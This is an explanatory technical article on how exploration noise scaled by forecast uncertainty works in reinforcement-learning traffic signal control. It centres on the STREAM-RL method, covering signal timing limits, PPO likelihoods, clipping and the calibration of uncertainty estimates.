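# Exploration noise scaled by forecast uncertainty: how it works in learned traffic signal control, and how large to make it

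## Learned traffic signal control and why it needs exploration

A learned traffic signal controller times traffic lights using a rule that a program has worked out from data, whereas an ordinary controller follows a timetable or conditions written by an engineer. The learned controller improves by comparing what happened under different timings, so it needs data on timings it would not normally choose. Deliberately gathering this data is called exploration, and a common way to do it is to add a random amount, called a perturbation or noise, to each decision. STREAM-RL, a traffic signal method that appeared in February 2026, adds more noise when the traffic forecast is less certain.

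### The signals at an intersection

Traffic at an intersection is divided into movements, such as northbound cars going straight or northbound cars turning left. A phase is the timing unit that controls one or more movements, and a cycle is one complete sequence of phases. Both definitions come from the glossary of National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, a US guide now in its second edition. Research on learned control, such as *VissimRL* (2026), often defines a phase more narrowly as a set of movements that can proceed at the same time without conflict.

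Each phase shows green, then yellow, then red, and four settings govern the change from one phase to the next. The typical values below come from the 2008 first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, which the second edition has replaced. The green times are for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less.

| Setting | Purpose | Typical value |
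|---|---|---|
| Minimum green | Gives drivers time to react to the green and matches what they expect | 7 to 15 s |
| Maximum green | Limits the delay to other movements | 40 to 60 s |
| Yellow change | Warns drivers that the right of way is ending | 3 to 6 s |
| Red clearance ("all-red") | Lets the intersection empty before conflicting traffic starts | 0.5 to 2 s |

Engineers derive the yellow and the red clearance from the movement of vehicles. The formula in the FHWA manual for the two together is

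CP = t + 1.47v / (2(a + 32.2g)) + (W + L) / (1.47v)

where t is the driver's reaction time in seconds, v the approach speed in miles per hour, a the braking rate, g the slope of the road, W the width of the intersection and L the length of a vehicle, with distances in feet. The first two terms give the yellow: time to react and then brake. The last term gives the red clearance, which is the time a vehicle needs to cross. For a 30 mph approach on a 4 per cent downgrade to an intersection 70 feet wide, the manual arrives at 5.6 seconds, of which 3.6 are yellow.

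A learned controller may not experiment with these two intervals. Under the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Highway Traffic Signals*, the state's text of the national standard, the yellow may not vary from cycle to cycle within a timing plan, and a controller may not shorten or omit the red clearance, with a narrow exception for certain left-turn sequences. A learned controller can vary the length of the greens and, in some designs, their order.

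A separate device, called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit, guards against the worst fault, a green light for two streams of traffic whose paths cross. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a primer from the planning council for the Kansas City region, describes it as additional hardware that overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition. The signals then flash, and the Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* prescribes flashing red on every approach. A learned controller has the same monitor as any other, so exploration noise should not be able to produce crossing greens. But the monitor is meant to catch faulty signals, not a poor division of green time, so a side street can queue for cycle after cycle without triggering it.

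Pre-timed control repeats a fixed plan. Actuated control uses vehicle detectors to extend a green while cars keep arriving, and ends it when a long enough gap appears or the green reaches its maximum length. Actuated control is the prevailing practice, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), although researchers often compare learned controllers only with fixed plans, which are easier to outperform.

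### Reinforcement learning at one intersection

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score better. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) applies this to a simulation of a single four-way intersection on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, using real hourly vehicle counts. Each part of this example is simple, which makes it convenient for learning the vocabulary.

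The state is what the controller observes. Here it consists of the number of halted vehicles and their accumulated waiting time in each lane, together with the current phase and how long that phase has run. The action is the length of the green, anywhere from 15 to 60 seconds. The order of the phases and the 3-second yellow stay fixed. After each action the controller receives a reward,

r = 0.3N − 0.3Q − 0.3(W/10)

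where N is the number of vehicles that got through, Q the number in the queues and W their cumulative waiting time, with the two penalties adjusted for the number of lanes. The policy, written π, is the learned function that maps a state to an action; in this study it is a small neural network. An episode is one complete run from start to finish, in this case a simulated day of 24 hours.

A good policy does not simply collect the largest reward at the next step. A long green on the main road scores well at once, and the queue it builds up on the side street costs points later. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) therefore states the goal in the standard way, as the largest possible return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

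R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Alsaqabi set the discount factor γ to 0.995, so a reward 200 decisions away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

In the simulator, the trained policy cut average delay by 46 per cent against a fixed plan and by 34 per cent against an actuated controller. The second figure may not hold against the equipment on most streets, because Alsaqabi's actuated controller sets each green in proportion to the queue and does not use the gap rule described above.

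Other designs give the controller different actions. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), the controller at each of nine intersections picks one of eight phases at every step, with a fixed clearance interval of 5 seconds. *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (Li, Niu and Yu, 2025) keeps the cycle length fixed and has one central controller shift green time between the two crossing roads, in small steps and at one intersection at a time. The type of action affects how the controller can explore, because noise can add three seconds to a green but can't be added to a phase such as "north–south left turn", which is a category rather than a quantity.

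### Learning with and without a world model

Alsaqabi's controller is model-free, meaning it learns which actions score well without learning to predict traffic. It needs a lot of experience to do this, and its training ran for 500,000 steps. If each step is one green and its yellow, that much experience at a real intersection would take between about three and a half months and a year of continuous operation.

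Model-based learning tries to get more out of each observation. The program first learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then practises on the model's predictions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *ModelLight*, brought this approach to traffic signals because, they argued, collecting massive training data at a real intersection is infeasible. Their method runs the controller on the intersection for a while and records each state s, action a, reward r and next state s′. It then fits several neural networks M to these records by minimising the average squared error

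‖(s′, r) − M(s, a)‖²

and each network starts from different random values and sees a different sample of the data. The controller next acts inside the networks. A network predicts what follows from an action, the policy responds to the predicted state, the network predicts again, and so on. Such a chain of predictions is an imagined rollout, and the policy learns from it much as it would from real traffic. In tests on real-world traffic datasets the method outperformed earlier learned controllers with substantially fewer interactions with the intersection itself.

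Huang and colleagues warned that any flaw in the model that generates imagined experience significantly influences the resulting policy, so they kept retraining their networks on fresh observations. The observations also have to be varied. If the controller has always given a certain queue 30 seconds of green, the records contain nothing about what 40 seconds would do, and a prediction for 40 seconds is an extrapolation.

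### Why a controller has to try other timings

A policy that always takes the action it currently rates highest can keep choosing an inferior action. Suppose a controller chooses between 20 and 30 seconds of green for a side street, and 30 seconds is better, with an average reward of −10 against −12. The controller tries each once. By chance, the 30-second green coincides with a burst of arrivals and scores −18, while the 20-second green scores −12. The controller then picks 20 seconds every time. Its estimate for 20 seconds settles near −12, but its estimate for 30 seconds stays at −18, because all the new data come from 20-second greens and can't correct it.

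The simplest remedy is to take a random action with a small probability. With eight phases, one decision every 30 seconds and a probability of 5 per cent, a controller would make 144 random choices a day, about 18 for each phase. That is enough to correct an early estimate that was too low by chance. However, a phase that serves an empty road gets as many random trials as one that serves a long queue.

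For a continuous action such as a green time, the usual remedy is Gaussian noise:

a = π(s) + η, with η drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c

If the policy proposes 30 seconds and c is 4 seconds, about two thirds of the greens will last between 26 and 34 seconds, and about one in twenty will fall outside the range from 22 to 38. The controller thus tries many timings close to the one it prefers and few that are far away. (Alsaqabi's learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, achieves something similar during training by drawing each action from a probability distribution, with a small bonus for keeping the distribution wide.)

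When c is the same in every state, the noise is fixed. A controller with fixed noise explores as much during a Tuesday rush hour, which it has encountered a hundred times, as on the first morning of a road closure.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Those two mornings differ in epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. If roadworks close a parallel street and a detour sends its traffic through an intersection where such a flow has never been recorded, the controller's forecasts for the turning movements will at first be little better than guesses. A few days of observations would improve them considerably, because more data generally reduces this kind of uncertainty.

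Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data cannot remove. An intersection approach that carries 600 vehicles an hour receives an average of 15 per 90-second cycle. If the vehicles arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 4, so 11 arrivals in one cycle and 19 in the next would not be unusual. Data from a thousand more cycles would give a very precise estimate of the average, but would not reveal how many vehicles will arrive in the next cycle.

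Both kinds of uncertainty appear in the Kuwait study. The simulator releases vehicles at random around the measured flow, which creates aleatoric uncertainty. Alsaqabi acknowledges that the available data don't cover incidents, bad weather or special events, so uncertainty about traffic in those conditions is largely epistemic. On a real street the two occur together, because traffic on an unfamiliar detour also arrives at random. Exploration needs to treat them differently, because trying unusual green timings can fill gaps in the data but can't make arrivals more regular.

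### Who bears the cost

Exploration in simulation harms nobody. Alsaqabi's controller explored only there, and its policy was frozen before evaluation. But a simulator only partly resembles the street. In this one, all vehicles are passenger cars, all drivers obey the signals, and the rate at which queues discharge is a software default that nobody checked against the site. To learn how real traffic responds, or to adjust to a detour that no simulation included, a controller has to gather at least some of its data in operation.

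On the street, each perturbation changes a green light that people are using. If noise cuts a green from 30 seconds to 22, about four cars in each lane have to wait for the next cycle, based on the two seconds per vehicle that FHWA's manual allows for clearing a queue. If noise lengthens the green, pedestrians have to wait longer to cross that road. None of these people agreed to take part in an experiment, and any better timings it leads to will mostly benefit people who come through later. Leaving out noise can also make road users worse off. The side street in the example above would keep getting 20 seconds of green indefinitely, when 30 would have worked better.

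## The rule that adds uncertainty-scaled noise to an action

In STREAM-RL, the standard deviation of the noise increases with the uncertainty of a traffic forecast instead of staying at a constant c. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) presents this rule as a small part of a larger system with a forecaster, an anomaly detector and a controller.

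### The system around the rule

The forecaster is a neural network that predicts traffic in each cell of a city map. The main dataset covers 10,357 taxis across 293 cells in Beijing. For each cell, the network outputs a predicted value and a standard deviation, which shows how far off the prediction is likely to be.

The anomaly detector compares the forecast with what then happened and calculates a p-value for each cell, which is roughly the probability of an error at least as unusual on an ordinary day. A very low p-value therefore suggests an accident or a road closure.

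The controller operates 16 intersections in a four-by-four grid in the traffic simulator SUMO and makes a decision every 15 minutes. Its state contains the local queues, waiting times and throughput, the forecasts with their uncertainties, the p-values, and the time of day and week. It predicts the next state by averaging the predictions of five world models. A safety filter replaces actions predicted to break a constraint. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm from the Kuwait study, trains the policy.

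The reward includes the usual terms for throughput, queues and delay, plus a penalty for high forecast uncertainty. This penalty encourages the policy to avoid the unpredictable conditions in which the exploration rule adds the most noise.

### From uncertainty to seconds of green

The rule is equation 82, in an appendix on training details:

a = π(s) + β · σ̄ · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

The policy π outputs an action π(s) for the current state s, and a is the action after noise is added. If the action consists of d numbers, such as d green times, then ε is a list of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The aggregated forecast uncertainty σ̄ is a single number that summarises the forecast's uncertainty across the network, and the exploration coefficient β converts it into a noise size. Chandra and colleagues explain the rule by saying that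 higher uncertainty triggers more exploration "to gather informative data".

Each component of ε has variance 1. Multiplying it by βσ̄ multiplies the variance by (βσ̄)², so every green time receives a perturbation with standard deviation βσ̄. The expected squared length of the whole perturbation is the sum of the d variances,

E‖βσ̄ε‖² = d(βσ̄)²

and its square root, βσ̄√d, is the root-mean-square length. With one green time for each of 16 intersections, the length is four times the standard deviation of a single green. Large deviations also become more common somewhere in the network. A single green strays more than two standard deviations from its planned value about 5 per cent of the time, but with 16 greens at least one of them does so in about half of all decisions.

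In an illustrative case, the planned green is 30 seconds and β is 10 seconds per unit of uncertainty. On a familiar weekday morning, σ̄ might be 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of 2 seconds, so about 95 per cent of greens will last between 26 and 34 seconds. On the first morning of a detour, σ̄ might be 0.8, which raises the standard deviation to 8 seconds and widens that range to between 14 and 46 seconds.

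The noise depends only on the product βσ̄, so β has units. If the forecaster reported its uncertainty in vehicles, with 100 vehicles to each old unit, σ̄ would be 20 on the familiar morning and 80 on the detour morning, and the same noise would need a β of 0.1 seconds per vehicle instead of 10. β also depends on the units of the action. Reinforcement learning software often rescales actions to run from −1 to 1. If that range stands for greens of 15 to 60 seconds, one unit is 22.5 seconds and a β of 10 becomes 0.44. A β that works in one system is therefore of little use in another unless both measure actions and uncertainty in the same way.

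Because σ̄ is one number for the whole network, a detour in the north of the grid also makes the greens in the south noisier.

### What legal limits do to the noise

A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so the noise can push a green time outside its permitted range. The usual solution is clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. The table clips green times to between 15 and 60 seconds, the range in the Kuwait study.

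| Planned green | Intended standard deviation | Greens of exactly 15 s | Average green | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 2 s | almost none | 30.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 30 s | 8 s | 3% | 30.1 s | 7.8 s |
| 18 s | 2 s | 7% | 18.1 s | 1.9 s |
| 18 s | 8 s | 35% | 19.9 s | 5.7 s |

Clipping hardly affects the 30-second green. But on the morning of the detour, it puts a third of the greens at the minimum for a side street with a planned green of 18 seconds, and raises the average green there by almost 2 seconds. The noise after clipping is smaller than βσ̄ and no longer averages zero.

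*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) distinguishes such a clipped distribution from a truncated one, in which no values pile up at the limits. A controller can produce a truncated distribution by redrawing until the green is within the range. But this raises the average further, to 22.6 seconds for the 18-second green, because it replaces every draw that was too short with a longer one.

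A distribution with built-in limits avoids both procedures. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) proposes the Beta distribution, which covers a finite interval. With parameters 2 and 4, and stretched over the range from 15 to 60 seconds, it has the mean of 30 seconds and standard deviation of 8 seconds that the detour morning requires. But with a mean of 18 seconds, only 3 seconds above the minimum, and the same standard deviation, it too would put most greens very close to the minimum.

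A fixed cycle length restricts the noise further. If an intersection has two greens that must add up to the same total in every cycle, the controller can't perturb them independently. It could subtract the average of the two perturbations from each, so that one road gains what the other loses. The standard deviation of each green then falls from 8 seconds to 5.7. With k greens, it is multiplied by √(1 − 1/k).

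### When the action is a phase

Some controllers choose which phase comes next. *Planning Under Observation Mismatch for Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a world model to compare sequences of phases. If the phases were numbered from 1 to 8, adding Gaussian noise to the number would change phase 3 to phase 4 more often than to phase 7, merely because of the numbering.

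Noise can instead act on the scores behind the choice. A policy for phases usually calculates a score z for each phase and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(phase k) ∝ exp(zₖ / τ)

The temperature τ determines how strongly the scores affect the choice of phase, and setting τ = βσ̄ makes it rise with the forecast's uncertainty. If three phases have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1, the controller picks the best phase 99 per cent of the time at σ̄ = 0.2. At σ̄ = 0.8, it picks the three phases 73, 21 and 6 per cent of the time, respectively. The controller explores more when the forecast is uncertain but still seldom chooses a phase with a very low score, such as one that serves an empty road.

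Another approach adds noise to the policy's parameters instead of the action. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) does this with Gaussian noise for language models, whose actions are also discrete. The method keeps the noise fixed for an entire rollout and reweights the resulting data because a slightly different policy produced them. The noise level would respond slowly to traffic, since a forecast that becomes uncertain halfway through a rollout could not change it until the next rollout.

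An action can also combine a phase with a duration. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) describes such action spaces, in which each discrete option has a continuous parameter. Equation 82 can then add noise to the duration as before, while the temperature controls how random the choice of phase is.

Chandra and colleagues do not define their controller's action. They say only that the intersections use NEMA dual-ring phasing, a standard American arrangement in which two sequences of phases run side by side. The action is probably continuous, because their safety filter corrects it in small steps by following a gradient. It is also unlikely to be a single phase, since holding one phase for 15 minutes would keep other drivers waiting far longer than the 120 seconds the constraints allow.

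### Likelihoods and gradients in PPO

PPO records a batch of decisions and then changes the policy in small steps. At each step it compares how likely the new and the old policy are to take each recorded action:

r = p_new(a | s) / p_old(a | s)

The score multiplies the ratio r by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the average action in that state. In STREAM-RL, raising r for a good action improves the score only until r reaches 1.2, and lowering r for a bad action improves it only until r reaches 0.8. This clipping keeps the policy from changing too much based on one batch.

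In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, programs calculate r from logarithms, because dividing very small probabilities is numerically unstable. Under equation 82 the log-probability is

log p(a | s) = −‖a − π(s)‖² / (2(βσ̄)²) − d log(βσ̄) − (d/2) log 2π

The noise is part of the policy's distribution, so the program has to save σ̄ with every decision and use it in this formula. If a programmer adds the noise outside the policy and lets the PPO software assume a fixed standard deviation, the ratios will be wrong. Suppose that on the detour morning the policy plans 30 seconds and the noise makes it 40. After a small training step, the policy would plan 31 seconds. With the correct standard deviation of 8 seconds, the ratio is 1.16. Software that assumed 2 seconds would compute 10.8. If the 40-second green turned out well, PPO would stop learning from it, because the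 computed ratio is above the limit of 1.2. If it turned out badly, the limit would not apply, and the decision would be weighted about nine times too heavily.

Correct likelihoods still leave a difficulty when the noise is small. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the planned green is

(a − π(s)) / (βσ̄)² = ε / (βσ̄)

which has a typical size of 0.125 per second when the standard deviation is 8 seconds, 0.5 when it is 2 seconds and 10 when it is a tenth of a second. It grows without limit as βσ̄ approaches zero. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for the gradient that PPO computes from a batch. Under mild conditions its expected size grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

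*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) shows that as the noise shrinks to zero, the average gradient approaches a finite limit, the gradient for a policy without noise. The random error in each gradient estimate, however, grows as the noise shrinks. If chance arrivals change the measured outcome of a decision by about 3 reward points, they add an error of about 3/8, or 0.4, when the noise is 8 seconds and 3/2, or 1.5, when it is 2 seconds. Averaging the larger error down to the same size takes 16 times as many decisions.

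The limit on r also takes effect sooner when the noise is small. *Beyond Fixed Morphologies* (2025), which studies policies with varying numbers of actions, gives an approximation for the share of recorded actions whose r stays within the limit. The next table applies this approximation to a policy that has changed every planned green by one second.

| Standard deviation of the noise | One green | 16 greens |
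|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 89% | 30% |
| 2 s | 30% | 5% |

Actions outside the limits can drop out of the update. With 16 greens and 2 seconds of noise, adjusting each green by one second is already a large change by PPO's measure.

Uncertainty-scaled noise puts these conditions in the same batch. Grieco and colleagues recommend a learning rate that shrinks with σ², but they studied a single noise level for all states. With 2 seconds of noise in familiar traffic and 8 seconds on the detour, their formula gives learning rates that differ by a factor of 16, while PPO normally applies one rate to the whole batch. A simple precaution is a lower limit on the noise, such as max(βσ̄, 1 second), though this adds some exploration in traffic that the forecaster already predicts well. STREAM-RL's forecaster can't output an uncertainty of exactly zero, and a term in its training discourages very small values,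 but the rule has no such minimum.

Many programs let the learning algorithm adjust the noise level. According to *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024), this breaks the known convergence proofs for a basic policy-gradient method, because the problem becomes less smooth as the noise shrinks. Taking the noise level from a separate forecaster has one theoretical advantage here, since a forecaster that stays fixed during policy training at least prevents the policy from shrinking its own noise.

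When a limit changes the proposed green time, it also matters which duration the program records. Suppose the proposed green, with noise added, is 12 seconds and the minimum raises it to 15. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) warns that putting 15 into the Gaussian formula introduces significant bias. The program can instead record 12 and treat the clipping as something the signal equipment does to the request, as *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does.

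Sources disagree about whether this second method is also biased. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* argues that it is, and *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a robotics paper, adds that the bias can push actions further and further out of range. Fujita and Maeda argue more convincingly that it is not. All requests below 15 seconds have the same consequences, so the gradient is correct on average for the controller that drivers experience, though noisier than necessary. They reduce this noise by replacing the log-probability of the particular request with the logarithm of the total probability of falling below the limit. That probability is about 3 per cent for the 30-second green on the detour morning.

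### Noise that lasts for 15 minutes

A decision every 15 minutes covers ten 90-second cycles. If the controller draws ε once per decision, the same perturbation applies to all ten. On the detour morning, a draw of one standard deviation below zero shortens the green from 30 to 22 seconds in each cycle, so the approach loses 80 seconds of green in total. If the controller drew new noise for every cycle, short and long greens would partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total change in green time would be 8√10, or about 25 seconds.

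The longer interval also reduces the number of separate experiments for each green from 960 a day to 96. But a sustained change can reveal effects that a single unusual green cannot, because a queue that grows slightly in each cycle may take several cycles to become noticeable. Correlated noise, which changes gradually from one decision to the next, is a compromise. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) found that mildly correlated noise worked best for PPO on continuous actions.

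The size of the noise also stays the same for the 15 minutes. If a crash blocks a lane two minutes after a decision, σ̄ can't change until the next decision.

### Two versions of the exploration rule

In the main text of their paper, Chandra and colleagues describe exploration differently. Equation 38 gives a probability of exploring:

P(explore) = sigmoid(w₁σ̄_forecast + w₂p̄ + w₃σ̄_W + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the mean forecast uncertainty, the mean anomaly p-value p̄ and the world model's uncertainty σ̄_W, which is the disagreement among its five members. The weights w and the constant b set the influence of each. Since a low p-value indicates an anomaly, w₂ must be negative for the controller to explore more during unusual events. The response would be slow, because the anomaly detector took a median of about 35 minutes to detect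 incidents in tests on recorded data.

Equations 38 and 82 lead to different behaviour. Suppose equation 38 depends only on the forecast, with w₁ = 3 and b = −3.5. The controller then explores in 5 per cent of its decisions when σ̄ is 0.2 and in 25 per cent when σ̄ is 0.8. On the detour morning, it would follow the plan exactly in three quarters of its decisions, whereas equation 82 would perturb them all. Unlike equation 82, equation 38 also works when the action is a choice between phases.

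Equation 38 does not specify what the controller does when it explores. It might choose at random among all permitted actions, or it might add the noise of equation 82. In the second case, adding 8-second noise 25 per cent of the time gives the same variance as adding 4-second noise every time. The training pseudocode cites equation 38 but not equation 82, so the published results may not have come from the rule with β.

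Chandra and colleagues report no value for β or the weights, although they list other settings such as PPO's limit of 0.2. It is also unclear whether the controller adds noise before or after the safety filter. The filter's pseudocode checks π(s) without noise. If the controller adds noise afterwards, the action it applies on the street is not the one that passed the check.

The purpose of the noise is also unclear from the pseudocode. The forecaster and the world model are trained before exploration starts, and the exploration loop updates only the policy and a function used by the safety filter. As written, the noisy actions can improve the policy but do not provide new data for either predictive model. Because the forecaster no longer changes, σ̄ does not fall for a given traffic situation as training continues. The noise would shrink only if someone reduced β or traffic became easier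 to predict.

### How much the noise contributed

The main evidence for faster learning comes from comparing a controller that had forecast uncertainty in its state with one that did not. The first reached 90 per cent of its final performance after 120,000 simulator steps, and the second after 240,000. If a step is one 15-minute decision, that is about three and a half years of traffic for the first and seven for the second.

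Chandra and colleagues attribute the improvement to both better exploration and a more informative state. They do not say whether the controller without uncertainty in its state still used uncertainty to explore. If it did, the rule did not cause the halving. Otherwise, the comparison changed both the state and the exploration, and the richer state could account for any part of the gain. The separate tests that remove one component at a time do not include a controller with fixed exploration noise or one with no exploration noise.

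The richer state affects the final reward, which fell from 15.1 to 11.8 when uncertainty was removed from the state. The lower figure is less than 90 per cent of 15.1, which is 13.6. If both tests used the same controllers, the 240,000 steps must therefore refer to the weaker controller reaching 90 per cent of its own final reward.

The code could show which exploration rule Chandra and colleagues ran and with what settings. They promised to release it once a conference or journal had accepted the paper. The preprint's public record lists a single version, dated 4 February 2026, and neither a revision nor the code appears to have been released since.

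## Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

The exploration noise in STREAM-RL is proportional to σ̄, a single number computed from 293 standard deviations, one for each cell of the city map. The forecaster estimates these standard deviations, and a calibration step can correct them. They are then averaged, first for each intersection and then over the whole network. Each step affects how much the green times vary.

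### A forecaster that estimates its own errors

Chandra and colleagues train the forecaster's predicted value μ and standard deviation σ by minimising the average, over all cells and times, of

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

where y is the traffic that then occurred. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of a normal probability density, so a low value means that the actual traffic was likely under the forecast. The first term penalises errors, but less so when σ is large, and the second penalises a large σ. If errors are typically 4 vehicles, the expression equals 2.7 at σ = 2, 1.9 at σ = 4 and 2.2 at σ = 8. The best σ is the root-mean-square error under similar conditions.

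σ therefore mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty. In the earlier example, where an approach averages 15 vehicles per cycle, even a perfect forecast of the average misses the actual count by about 4, so σ settles near 4 however much data the forecaster has.

σ can also reflect some epistemic uncertainty. If the records include a few public holidays with poor forecasts, the network can learn to output a larger σ on holidays. But if a detour is unlike anything in the records, the network has no past errors to learn from. It extrapolates, and may output the same σ as on a normal morning. This kind of forecaster therefore may not produce the rise in σ̄ from 0.2 to 0.8 in the earlier detour example.

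Random variation also grows with the amount of traffic. The standard deviation is about 4 when an average of 15 vehicles arrive per cycle, and 1.2 when an average of 1.5 arrive. Unless the forecaster uses units that adjust for volume, the rule will add more exploration noise in a familiar rush hour than on a quiet night.

Chandra and colleagues add λ(log σ)² to the loss to keep σ from becoming very small or very large. This term is zero at σ = 1 and pulls every estimate towards 1. They do not report λ, but with λ = 0.1, a true error of 0.2 would give a σ of about 0.24, and a true error of 5 would give a σ of about 4.4. This would somewhat shrink the differences in uncertainty that the exploration rule depends on.

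The forecaster also splits traffic into a regular trend and a residual, with a standard deviation for each, and combines them as

σ² = σ_trend² + σ_res² + 2ρσ_trendσ_res

The network learns the correlation ρ between the two errors. If their standard deviations are 3 and 4, the standard deviation of their sum is 5 when the errors are independent and close to 7 when ρ is close to 1.

In one test, Chandra and colleagues trained the forecaster on squared error alone. The share of outcomes inside its 90 per cent prediction intervals fell from 91.4 to 87.2 per cent. The controller's reward fell from 15.1 to 13.6, and the share of episodes without a constraint violation fell from 95.2 to 90.8 per cent. The forecasts also became less accurate, so the poorer control may not be due to the uncertainty estimates.

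### Disagreement between models

STREAM-RL has a second source of uncertainty in its five world models. If Wₖ is the prediction of model k and μ_W is the average of the five, the ensemble variance is

σ_W²(s, a) = (1/5) Σₖ (Wₖ(s, a) − μ_W(s, a))²

Predicted queues of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 vehicles have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. If the predictions are 11.9, 12, 12, 12 and 12.1, the standard deviation falls to 0.06.

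This disagreement is closer to epistemic uncertainty because each model largely averages out random variation. After thousands of cycles on a familiar approach, all five models have learned nearly the same average queue, however much individual queues vary. On a new detour, the data do not determine the average queue, so the predictions depend partly on each network's random starting values and tend to differ. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty because models with the same design and data can make the same mistake, and a standard deviation estimated from five predictions is typically off by about a third.

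When each model also outputs its own variance, an ensemble can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard division, in which the total variance is the sum of an aleatoric part, the mean of the models' variances, and an epistemic part, the variance of their means. With an aleatoric variance of 16 and the disagreement variance of 2 from the example, the total standard deviation is 4.2, compared with 4.0 if the models agreed. A controller that scales its noise by the total would barely increase its noise in response to this disagreement.

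The disagreement σ_W appears only in equation 38, which gives the probability of exploring, and not in equation 82, the rule with β. This is an odd choice if the noise is meant to gather informative data, because σ_W is the better guide to where data are missing. Using it would also take little extra computation, because the controller already runs the five models.

An ensemble of forecasters might work less well. The survey calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) found that they added little for networks that, like STREAM-RL's forecaster, pass information between neighbouring points on a graph.

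One of their eight datasets was the PEMS road network, where the task was to estimate traffic speeds at unmeasured locations. They scored each method with the Gaussian likelihood loss described above (lower is better).

| Method | Likelihood loss | Typical speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Same mean and standard deviation everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
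| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant baseline, but it scored much worse overall because its uncertainty estimates were so overconfident. They were low almost everywhere, while those from the Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats nearby points as similar, rose with distance from the measured locations. In the other tests, ensembles of ten networks did no better than ensembles of five.

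Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse. They attribute it to the networks all fitting the measured points and making similar predictions for neighbouring points, which leaves little room for disagreement between the measured points. They prove a bound on the disagreement under these two conditions. Filling in a map differs from forecasting a detour, but the result is a reason not to treat low disagreement between graph networks as evidence of sufficient data. The Bayesian graph network did better than the ensemble, so the problem does not affect every uncertainty estimate from a graph network.

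### Calibration and its effect on the noise

Even for ordinary traffic, σ can be too small or too large. Conformal prediction corrects this by checking past forecasts. It takes a period that the forecaster was not trained on and divides the size of each error by the predicted standard deviation:

R = |y − μ| / σ

It then finds q, the 90th percentile of these scores, and uses μ ± qσ as the prediction interval. About 90 per cent of outcomes will fall inside this interval as long as future traffic resembles the calibration period, whatever the shape of the error distribution. For normally distributed errors and a correct σ, q is 1.64. If q is 2.1, the errors were larger than predicted, and multiplying σ by 2.1/1.64, or 1.28, would correct for this.

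The same correction makes the exploration noise 28 per cent larger if β is unchanged. On the detour morning, the standard deviation of a green's duration would rise from 8 seconds to 10.2, with no change in traffic and no decision to explore more.

Corrections can be larger than this. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates forest biomass from satellite data. The errors of an ensemble trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss had a spread 1.76 times as large as predicted. Correcting by that factor would increase 8 seconds of noise to 14. To keep the noise at 8 seconds, an engineer would have to divide β by 1.76, reducing it from 10 to 5.7.

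One new value of β may not be enough after recalibration. STREAM-RL sorts the map cells into 15 clusters with similar past errors and calculates a separate q for each. If the factor is 1.1 for one cluster and 1.8 for another, recalibration also changes the relative amount of noise in different parts of the city.

STREAM-RL also adjusts its intervals during operation. It starts from a permitted miss rate α of 10 per cent and lowers the rate after a miss, which widens the next interval:

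α_next = α + 0.05(0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. One miss lowers α from 0.10 to 0.055, which widens the interval by 17 per cent if errors are normal. A second consecutive miss lowers α to 0.01, making the interval 57 per cent wider than at the start. A third makes α negative, and the formula then requires an infinitely wide interval. Noise tied to the interval's width would therefore need a cap.

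The appendix to the STREAM-RL paper gives this update with the opposite sign. With that sign, a miss would narrow the interval and make further misses more likely, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

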